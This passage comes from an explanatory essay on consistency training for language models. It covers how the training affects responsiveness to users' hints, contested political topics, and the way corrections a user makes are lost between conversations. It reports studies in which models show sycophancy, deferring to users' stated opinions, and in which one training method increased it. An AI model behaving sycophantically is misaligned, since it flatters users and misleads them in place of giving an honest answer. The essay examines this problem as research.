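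The training also made the models less responsive to users who were right. On questions the models would otherwise have got wrong, a hint naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as one naming another wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the training teaches models to give hints less weight, not to evaluate them. This may matter little for euthanasia, because a user's bare opinion is hardly a reason to change an answer. It would matter if the models also began to ignore good arguments, and Gupta and colleagues cite other studies in which reducing sycophancy made models worse at changing their answers for good reasons.

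Because the model supplies its own targets, the training can also preserve its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency methods raised sycophancy in its test models by an average of 4.1 percentage points, while the baseline of training the models on their own answers had almost no effect. The comparisons were small, and only one of the methods differed significantly from that baseline.

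Researchers have begun to apply the method to contested subjects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs prompts about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and compares the model's tone and helpfulness. This comparison, like Anthropic's test of even-handedness, measures whether the model treats two sides equally, not whether its view stays the same.

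Training away a framing effect would be harder than training away the effect of a user's hint. The question without the hint is an obvious standard, but neither wording of the disease problem is a neutral version to judge the other against.

### After the conversation ends

A user may persuade a chatbot that two of its answers about euthanasia conflict, and the chatbot may settle on one of them for a good reason. Its next conversation will normally start without that correction unless the product has a memory feature, which usually helps only the same user.

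The closest human counterpart is someone who resolves a contradiction in her views on Monday and has forgotten the resolution by Friday. This may be fairly common. Sommer and Lombrozo did not check whether their participants' revisions lasted. If people are consistent only across the beliefs they are thinking about at the same time, the old belief about whales could return once they stop thinking about mammals. But people can also remember a correction and apply it in other conversations. When participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retests switched sides, roughly two-thirds of the switches lasted at least another week, though few seem to have come from reasoning through a contradiction.

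The difference adds up over many conversations. Suppose an adviser contradicts herself on 20 topics, and her clients point out ten of the contradictions. If she remembers the corrections, ten contradictions remain. A model that starts with the same 20 and accepts the same ten corrections in separate conversations still has all 20 when the next user arrives.

Usually only the developer can make a lasting repair to a model, and can do so by collecting the contradictions that users report and training the next version on them. But the developer would then choose which of the conflicting answers to keep, and might not pick the one that the user and the model had settled on.
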